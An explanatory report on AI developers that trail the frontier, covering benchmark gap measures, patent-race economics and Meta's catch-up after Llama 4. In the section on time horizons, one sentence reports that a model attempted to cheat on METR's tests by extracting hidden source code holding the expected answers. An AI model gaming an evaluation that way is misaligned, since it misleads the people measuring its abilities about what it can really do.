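# How AI developers behave once they fall behind the frontier

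## What it means to be behind the frontier

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers compete to build the most capable model, and the order among them changes often. A leader is a developer with a model at the frontier, and a trailing developer is one whose best model is measurably less capable than the leader's. The gap between them is usually expressed as the number of months the trailing developer needs to match a score the leader has already reached.

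A developer that falls behind can spend more, gamble on a breakthrough, skip safety tests, give its technology away or stop competing. Economists were modelling choices of this kind long before chatbots existed. The choice also matters outside the company, because a badly tested model can harm people who never bought it.

### Who led and who trailed in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every other public model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on a composite of nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. Google came third among the companies.

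*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the main Chinese developers a few weeks earlier, in late October.

| Developer | Country | Model | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (November) |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 (November) |
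| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 (November) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (October) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 (October) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 (October) |

Other trailing developers include Meta (maker of the Muse models), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), Alibaba (Qwen), the French company Mistral, and Amazon, which released a model named Ergo on December 1.

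### Compute, weights and access

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability scale with about an eleventh of the compute. xAI's Grok 4 may have used seven or eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but it scored slightly below both models.

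So compute alone does not determine who leads. In separate work, Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. A trailing developer can therefore match last year's frontier with far less compute than the leader used, but the leader gets no such saving when it develops the next frontier model.

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer only closed access to their best models, which means they keep the weights on machines they control and sell use of the models through an app or a programming interface. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run them, whatever the licence says about their use. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) points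 out that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but anyone can still download the weights.

Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers release both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

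Much of the published work on gaps compares open-weight models with closed ones, which doesn't quite match the distinction between followers and leaders. In December 2026, the best open-weight models all trailed the best closed ones, but so did some closed models, including Google's.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest way to measure how far a model is behind the frontier is to subtract its benchmark score from the leader's. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points below the best model on the Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the previous version of the index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was 3 points. The gap widened because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and 60% of the new index rests on private questions or held-out answers. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their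 developers tune more for the public ones.

That episode supports the argument in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that every benchmark belongs to an era and that a single fixed set will misstate the gap over time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that a benchmark score can rank models but that nothing guarantees each additional point represents the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to be linear, so that a ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale, but it warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

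METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed measuring models by their time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes a person. Mozilla puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about twelve hours. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

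Hours of work are easier to picture than index points, but they rest on thinner data than the smooth trend suggests. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. In June METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

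The third measure converts a score into time. Take the trailing model's score, find the first day on which any leading model had reached it, and count the days since. In symbols, if F(d) is the best score that any public closed model had reached by day d, and s is the trailing model's score, then the gap on day t is

gap(t) = t − (the earliest d for which F(d) ≥ s).

Raschka's figures are a worked example. They use the Progress Index, a second scale from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis builds it with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so that models released years apart can share one scale. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337. The first public closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, 93 days (about three months) earlier. Amazon's Ergo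 had a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on June 9, 177 days (nearly six months) before December 3.

The count of days behind rises by one each day until the developer releases something better. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and its lag grew to 93 days without a better release from Moonshot. The count is also unaffected by the leader's later releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, with a Progress Index score of 368, on November 9, but this added no extra days to Kimi's lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same point with a case from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time was already at 60. Months behind and points behind measure different things, so a developer can look close on one while losing ground on the other.

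### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch put the average gap between open and closed models at four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla's September estimate was 4.4 months. Both look close to Raschka's three months for Kimi, though some of the agreement is luck.

For each day in its study period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the frontier was no better than that model. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and leniently counted the open model as level with the frontier if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka used the stricter rule, so the fair comparison is between Raschka's three months and Epoch's six.

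Part of that difference comes from timing. Raschka measured on one day, a month after a strong release from Moonshot, while Epoch averaged over five months, including the long waits between releases. They also used different scales and models.

Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons. If the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and open models lag by 4.4 months, a closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as an open one can. When the closed model can handle twelve-hour tasks, the open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. The same lag means a larger gap when the frontier moves faster. At the pace in Faisal's account, a doubling every 3.6 months, the closed model could handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

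The best open-weight models of 2026 therefore seem to be three to six months behind the frontier, with Amazon at about six. The true gap may well be larger, because Raschka and Epoch both point out that developers may hold stronger models than they have released, and neither count includes those. The gap also varies by field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

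### Behind in technology, behind in business

A company can lead on benchmarks while trailing in the market. In spring 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which quickly ranked near the top on the main benchmarks. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that news emerged in the same weeks that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. After its coding tool went viral, Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses.

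A developer can also attract many customers while behind the frontier. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to whichever model they choose. According to Mozilla's figures from the service, DeepSeek took first place in weekly requests on August 3 from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks, and open-weight models filled eight of the top ten places by volume that month. DeepSeek's models were then far behind the frontier. The figures show that many customers will accept a weaker model, but they don't prove that DeepSeek led the market, because OpenRouter handles only part of all AI use and its customers are probably price-conscious. Here, "trailing" refers only to the technical gap.

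It also helps to know whether a developer has ever led. OpenAI has lost the lead and won it back. xAI is a less obvious former leader. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Grok 4 held METR's record with a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes until GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. On Epoch's broader scale, Grok 4 was only level with OpenAI's older o3, so xAI's lead was narrow. Amazon and Moonshot have never led overall. A former leader probably has investors and staff who expect it to lead again, while a company that has always followed can build its business on arriving later and charging less. In September, Mozilla put the best open model's price at 60% of the closed leader's.

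### Hard cases

For a time in June 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could use its best model, Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the model as not currently available and rated it 1818 on a test of professional work. The frontier covers all models in existence, so Fable 5 still counted. Without it, Anthropic would still have led OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but by 107 points instead of 287, since Anthropic's next model scored 1638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. A model that its developer has never shown to anyone is harder to place, because outsiders cannot score it. Its developer may lead without rivals knowing, and rivals will react to the gap they can see. Every measured gap given above counts only models that outsiders have been able to test.

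Some developers lead in only one field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on one coding test in October, when it was 12 points behind overall. It makes sense to describe such a developer as leading in coding but behind overall. Anthropic's revenue suggests that a lead in coding is valuable, so a company in that position may not behave like one that is behind.

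Some companies keep swapping places. GPT-5.2 led the Intelligence Index at the start of 2026, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first. In September, it scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 each on a revised set of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra in late October, and Google's best score rose from 50 to 60 over the next three weeks.

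A one-point deficit that lasts a month hardly counts as falling behind, because a trailing developer is by definition measurably behind and the margins of error are wide. Epoch's intervals for the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in spring 2026 overlap almost entirely. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed those two models at the top of the ECI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI are best treated as joint leaders in December 2026. Google was close enough that one release could have changed its position. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon were trailing on any overall measure.

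### What a trailing developer can do

A developer in that position has these responses open to it, and it can combine several:

- dropping out, which means ending the attempt to build frontier models
- catch-up, or spending or working harder than the leader in order to close the gap
- a long-shot bet, a choice with widely spread outcomes that a developer takes because an average result would leave it behind; a bet that pays off can lead to leapfrogging, a move from behind the leader to ahead of it
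- corner-cutting, or reducing testing, safeguards or security to move faster, so that some of the added risk falls on others
- strategic disclosure, or giving away knowledge or technology, such as model weights, to reduce what a rival can earn from it
- moving to a niche, selling the company or merging with another
- raising rivals' costs, by seeking rules, lawsuits or contracts that burden competitors more than oneself
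- stopping on purpose

Several of these can raise or lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass-casualty misuse of AI, loss of human control over it, or other harm on a similar scale.

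## Whether a trailing firm gives up or chases

The most basic choice for a firm that has fallen behind is whether to keep going. Economists study this choice with models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery wins a valuable patent. Depending on what a model assumes about how research works, the trailing firm may quit at once, stay in but spend less than the leader, or work harder than the leader. Which of these results applies to AI depends on which assumptions hold there.

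### How a small lead can end a race

The starkest result comes from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983). In its simplest model, two firms compete for one patent, and each pays the same cost per year while it does research. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on how long it has been doing research. Neither firm can speed up, so the one that starts first keeps its lead in experience for as long as it continues.

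Discovery in this model depends partly on luck, so a firm that starts only a day behind would have almost an even chance of making the discovery first, but it still gives up. The model assumes that one firm working alone would expect a profit, but that two firms racing to the end would both expect a loss. Research loses money at first, when a discovery is unlikely, and becomes profitable once a firm has enough experience. The firm with the head start reaches that point first. From then on it will stay in the race whatever its rival does, so the rival can expect only a loss. Both firms can work this out on the first day, so the second one never starts spending.

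Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount. It requires that the market is too small for two firms, that the follower has no way to overtake, and that neither firm can commit in advance to continuing regardless. If the follower could commit, the leader might be the one to leave.

### A race in two stages

A follower has more reason to stay in the race if research comes in stages, because a lucky breakthrough can put it ahead of a more experienced rival. The formulas from the 1983 paper illustrate this for a race in which firms must make a preliminary invention before they can start on the patentable design.

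Let the prize V be 100. In the second stage, each firm has a success rate θ of 0.5 a year, so a firm working alone would wait two years on average. Research costs c₂ = 20 a year, and the discount rate r is 0.05. A firm that is alone in the second stage has a position worth

M = (θV − c₂) / (r + θ) = (50 − 20) / 0.55 ≈ 54.5.

The top line is the expected gain per year minus the cost. The bottom line reflects how soon the race is likely to end and how much the firm discounts later income. If both firms reach the second stage, either can end the race, and each position is worth

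W = (θV − c₂) / (r + 2θ) = 30 / 1.05 ≈ 28.6.

Now suppose one firm has made the preliminary invention and the other hasn't. The follower's success rate in the first stage is also 0.5 a year. Success would only put it in a two-firm contest for the prize of 100, and a place in that contest is worth 28.6. Its expected gain is therefore 0.5 × 28.6, or 14.3 a year, and it stays only if the first stage costs less than that a year.

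| After the rival's breakthrough | First stage costs 20 a year | First stage costs 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's expected gain per year | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Follower's choice | quits | stays |
| Value of the follower's position | 0 | 4.1 |
| Value of the leader's position | 54.5 | 42.2 |

At a cost of 20, both firms still race until one of them breaks through, because the first to do so gets the second stage to itself. Entering is worthwhile only because the firm that falls behind will quit promptly. Each firm expects to gain about 6.9 from entering, but would expect to lose about 1.6 if neither ever quit.

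The success rates are constant, so a head start within the first stage makes no difference. If experience raises the first-stage success rate, the follower may quit at the start, race for a limited time, or stay until the leader breaks through, depending on the parameter values.

A follower can also have a chance of catching up when the leader can't immediately see its progress. In a third model, Fudenberg and colleagues let each firm advance one or two steps per period, with two steps costing more than twice as much as one. Firms see each other's progress only after the period ends, so a follower one step behind might draw level by taking two steps while the leader takes one. A follower two or more steps behind would still be behind after gaining that one step, so it drops out.

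Suppose a leader has one step left and a follower has two, the prize is 100, and the slow pace costs 8 and the fast one 20. If the follower always quit, the leader would go slowly, which would make chasing worthwhile, but if the follower always chased, the leader would go fast and chasing would be pointless. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random, with the leader going slowly 40% of the time and the follower chasing 24% of the time.

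A larger prize keeps a follower that is one step behind competing for more of the race, but it has no such effect on one that is two steps behind. Even a very large reward may therefore not keep every firm in the race.

### Staying in but spending less

The firms in the two-stage example pay a fixed cost or leave. Most real companies can also choose how much to spend.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race with a finish line and found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to the race in *Racing with Uncertainty* and found that the follower stays in but makes less effort than the leader, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same for a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches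 up.

The leader spends more because it has more to gain from its next success. In the example above, with a first-stage cost of 10, winning the patent would raise the value of the leader's position from 42.2 to 100, a gain of 57.8. A breakthrough would raise the value of the follower's position from 4.1 to 28.6, a gain of 24.5. If both firms could pay to improve their chances of success, the leader would pay more. The follower then tends to fall further behind, a pattern economists call increasing dominance.

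### Working harder than the leader

An older kind of model has no leaders or followers. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) analyses a race in which a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now. Its past research gives it no advantage, so both firms spend the same.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, made past work count. In that model a firm's success rate is

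h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u is current effort and z is the firm's stock of knowledge. The weights λ and γ set how much each contributes. Effort adds to the stock, and some of the stock decays each year as people leave or forget. Setting γ to zero brings back Reinganum's case.

A firm with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending, because what it already knows may still produce the discovery. The follower doesn't have such a stock to rely on. If each extra unit of knowledge helps no more than the last (ψ of 1 or below), the follower outspends the leader throughout. If each unit helps more than the last (ψ above 1), the follower may spend less at first and outspend the leader only after it has built up enough knowledge.

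Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. Apart from a few runs with numerical problems, the follower always worked harder than the leader when ψ was 1. When ψ was 2, the follower worked harder at every point in only 13% of cases. The knowledge gap still shrank at every point in 68% of those cases, partly because the leader had more knowledge to lose.

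A follower can outspend the leader and still be likely to lose. In one run, the leader began with a large stock and the follower with none. The follower spent more than the leader throughout and narrowed the gap, but its overall chance of winning was only about 28%.

The result also depends on the formula adding knowledge and current spending together, which means a firm with enough knowledge could win without spending anything more. Doraszelski points out that if knowledge helped only in combination with current spending, the leader would get more from each dollar, and the model would move back towards increasing dominance.

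| Model | What determines success | What the trailing firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, one stage | experience that the follower can't overtake | quits at once |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, two stages | luck, which can reverse the order | may race, then quits or stays depending on the cost |
| Harris and Vickers | effort and luck, with more to gain near the finish | stays but spends less |
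| Reinganum | current spending only | spends the same |
| Doraszelski | current spending plus stored knowledge | eventually spends more |

Another reason for a challenger to try harder is that it has fewer sales to lose. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests and its profit if it doesn't. If a firm already sells the best product, a new one would partly replace its own sales. Reinganum's *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1983) showed that when innovation is uncertain, an established monopolist invests less in it than a challenger does.

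### The evidence from disk drives

The best-known test of these models comes from the disk-drive industry. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Rivalry with a particular leader probably matters less in those cases, which supports the idea that firms were responding to the race. Doraszelski cites similar findings from other industries. High-end computer makers that fell behind the technological frontier tried to catch up, and chemical companies raised their research spending when rivals did.

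Lerner's result is about who innovates, but a trailing firm could launch more new products than the leader and still never take the lead. *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) points out that Lerner's work and similar studies didn't test whether firms that innovate in one period go on to do so in the next.

Data on storage density (how much information fits on a given area of disk) cover more of the industry's history. The technology leader in one year was less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind it. Firms much further back also stayed in business longer than winner-take-all models predict. Attempts to explain their survival by strategic positioning had little success. Improvement looked more like a random process that favoured the leaders only on average.

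The type of innovation also mattered. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that established manufacturers were slower than newcomers to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. The established firms could make the change more cheaply and had strong reasons to move first, but new drives would reduce sales of their old ones. Igami estimated that this cannibalization explained at least 51% of the delay. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* found support in data from 1977 to 1997 for a model in which small firms market their own innovations when they pioneer a new generation, while leaders in mature generations keep their lead.

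The disk-drive evidence counts against the prediction that a small gap makes a follower quit. It mostly concerns firms close behind the leader, in an industry where they could compete again on each new generation of products.

### Which assumptions fit AI

AI developers have so far competed over one model after another, whereas a patent race ends when somebody wins. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. A developer that misses one generation therefore soon gets another chance. Reinganum modelled a similar sequence of innovations, in which each winner holds a monopoly until a challenger displaces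 it.

Short product lives also mean that a developer that quits soon loses customers. A firm that drops out of a patent race loses only what it has already spent, but an AI developer has existing customers to lose as well. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use implies that a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose share at a rate that would remove about 87% of it in a year. Avoiding that loss is part of the incentive to continue, as Gilbert defines it.

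The same figures weaken one reason for expecting an AI leader to delay new products. A disk-drive maker could protect sales of its old product for a while by delaying the new one, but an AI developer that does this will probably lose most of its old product's sales to rivals.

OpenRouter's customers are mainly application developers who can switch models easily. Companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly, so these rates may overstate how quickly the whole market turns over. The comparison with repeated races would also fail if one generation of models gave its owner a permanent advantage, because the contest would then be much more like a race for a single patent.

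Three developers each had more than 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter throughout the year to May 2026, so coming second or third can earn money. In the two-stage race, the follower quits at the higher first-stage cost of 20 if only the first firm to finish wins a prize. It would stay if the second firm to finish also won a prize worth more than about 66.

A good second place keeps a trailing AI developer working because it has to finish to collect the reward. In Doraszelski's model, the loser instead profits by imitating the winner's discovery. As imitation becomes more valuable, both firms spend less and the race turns into a waiting game, so easy copying encourages a trailing developer to let the leader go first.

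It is unclear whether the market can pay for several developers at the frontier. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much value OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lost in 2025. Under most of their assumptions, each company's models lost more value than the company had left from revenue after paying to run them. The estimate is only illustrative because neither company discloses how much it spends on individual models and how much on longer-lasting research. Both companies' revenue was also growing fast. But investors have been covering costs that sales did not yet cover, and a trailing developer's decision to stay in the race may depend on whether they continue.

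In the two-stage example, the leader's breakthrough does nothing to help the follower repeat it. That describes AI poorly, because matching an old frontier gets cheaper every year. The follower quits when the first stage costs 20, but it would stay if the leader's breakthrough cut that cost below 14.3 or raised the yearly success rate from 0.5 to more than 0.7.

Leaks help a follower reach a level the leader has already passed, but they do less to help it take the lead. In the 1983 models, the hope of taking the lead keeps a follower racing when the market is too small for two firms. A developer that depends on leaked knowledge may stay in business indefinitely at a steady distance behind the leader.

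By the logic of the 1983 model, unreleased AI models should encourage a trailing developer to chase, because it can catch up before the leader has time to respond. Secrecy could also lead a developer to waste effort and a lot of money on a race it would have left if it had known that it was two steps behind rather than one.

Experience makes an AI developer better at training models, but the developer still needs chips, staff and a new training run to produce the next one. This is closer to Doraszelski's suggested variation, in which past knowledge helps only in combination with current spending. That assumption favours the leader because it largely removes the leader's main reason to reduce its effort.

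Zhang and colleagues found that a developer's gain from a release shrank over time, on average. In 47 cases where a developer's own release moved it up relative to the five leading developers, the gain fell from 0.51 standard deviations of model capability at first to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Across all months, though, developers' relative positions barely changed over half a year, so those that were behind tended to stay behind.

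### A race of repeated releases

Zhang and colleagues also modeled the race between developers, using their estimates of how buyers respond to better models. Suppose three equally good developers each have 27% of the market, with open-weight models and other alternatives making up the rest. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead raises its share to 46%, and one that falls the same distance behind drops to 14%. A 50% chance of each outcome gives an average share of 30%, more than the 27% from keeping level.

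Developers in this model therefore prefer to jump ahead or fall back, and there is no stable outcome in which all of them keep pace. When developers could adjust their investment continuously, one that was 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, while one the same distance ahead invested at the pace of the frontier. The frontier advanced by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so 0.3 standard deviations is roughly three and a half months of progress.

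A second version has two developers and treats investment as a series of separate releases. Each month, a developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or keeps selling its current one. The outcome depends on that cost.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer each year | Changes of leader each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 |
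| 0.6–0.8% | 4 | 8 |
| 1–3% | no stable pattern | no stable pattern |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In the model, the two developers never release in the same month, and they take turns in the lead. The trailing one always comes back because any developer that pays for a release goes straight to the frontier, however far behind it was. That assumption is reasonable for two companies with similar research and compute, but not for a developer that would first have to acquire both.

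Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places on benchmarks during 2026, much as this version predicts. Revenue rankings were steadier. Anthropic earned the most revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks studied, although the lead changed hands eleven times. It stayed ahead by releasing often, and its typical frontier model came out one week after a rival's.

Developers of open-weight models fit the prediction less well. The best of them are three to six months behind, which is around or beyond the distance at which a developer in the continuous version nearly stops investing. But the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026, or from about nine months to four and a half at the average pace of progress. Moonshot and Amazon were still releasing new open-weight models late in 2026.

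The model treats open-weight models as a background alternative sold at cost, so it leaves out how their developers decide whether to give up or chase. It also leaves out cheap imitation and owners with other sources of income, either of which could keep a developer going even when it is so far behind that investment is unprofitable in the model.

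## Catching up by spending, hiring and copying

Meta kept competing by using its advertising business to fund an 18-month recovery. Every trailing developer can also copy the leader to some extent, because the leader has already done part of the work.

### Why following can cost less than leading

A follower can concentrate on the approaches that worked for the leader without repeating all its failed experiments. Even when a leader keeps its methods secret, rivals can see from a new product that the goal is reachable. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), in September 2024 and published little about its training. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and described its method in detail, which made it even easier for other developers to build one.

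Waiting also saves compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that is g months behind needs 6^(−g/12) of what the leader used. That is 64% after three months, 41% after six and 17% after a year. Moonshot did much better than this with Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 using about 9% of GPT-5's estimated compute. Some of the difference may be error in the estimate, but Moonshot may also have saved compute in ways the industry average doesn't capture.

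Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that never appears in a paper, including which ideas failed. They can't legally take code or documents with them, but California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

These savings aren't automatic. Meta had money, chips and access to everything DeepSeek published, yet its first reasoning model came out 19 months after o1.

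### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights in April 2025. An "experimental chat version" of Maverick, different from the one Meta released, ranked second with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed this ranking to the released model, then corrected the mistake.

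LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that the entry was one of several versions it was trying out and was optimized for chat. The leaderboard's rules did not forbid customized models, and the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta didn't tell readers that the results might not apply to the model they could download. The downloadable model came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

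A drop of 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to one test. A trailing developer has a particular reason to do this, since customers, investors and potential recruits use such rankings to judge whether it is still competitive. In this case the tactic failed within days and added to the damage from a release that critics already considered a dud.

### Meta's recovery

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was to join Meta as part of the deal (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). On June 30 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put all the company's AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang. The memo about the change, which Goldman (2025) obtained for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*,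 named 11 researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million (Fortune, 2025), though he was losing staff to Meta at the time and was not a neutral source. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) later described reports of total pay packages, including shares, in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, compared the departures to a burglary. OpenAI began to revise its own pay, so Meta's campaign cost it money even for researchers who stayed.

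Meta released Muse Spark, the new organization's first model, on April 8, 2026. It was also Meta's first reasoning model, and unlike Llama it was closed. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Meta reported a score of 89.5%, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 93% for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark beat all of them on a difficult health benchmark, but Meta acknowledged that it was behind in coding and long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which put it in the top five, according to The Decoder. A Meta executive told Axios that the model was competitive but did not set a new state of the art (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

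Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Its new model came out a year after Maverick, and at Epoch's industry-wide average rate of improvement, the compute needed would fall to about a sixth in that time. Most of the gain could therefore have come from ideas already spreading among developers, which Meta's new staff would have known well.

Meta kept Muse Spark small so it could test its methods cheaply before using them on larger models. In September it released an update, Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang told Axios was "very competitive with frontier models" (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). On October 12 it released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which Meta trained at a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's overhaul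 to 14 months earlier. The order of events suggests that Meta first recovered through better methods and people, and only then made full use of its computing power.

### How close Meta came

Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also judged Meta's new models to be behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google.

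Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with the version that relies mostly on private questions and held-out answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50.

| Model | Older index, mid-October | New index, late October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
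| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or less |

When the tests changed, Meta's model went from three points ahead of OpenAI's best model to at least seven behind it, though neither model had changed. Open-weight models also fell behind. Meta had argued in its announcement that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than its predecessors' results would suggest, because it was built on a larger base model. That may be true, but Meta was comparing it with its own earlier models, not with its rivals' models. Muse Wonder Full did score higher than any other model on one part of the new index, a test of work with PDF documents.

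The standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new index and cost $6.95 per test task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Meta did better with cheap models. Its Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost, and no cheaper model scored as high.

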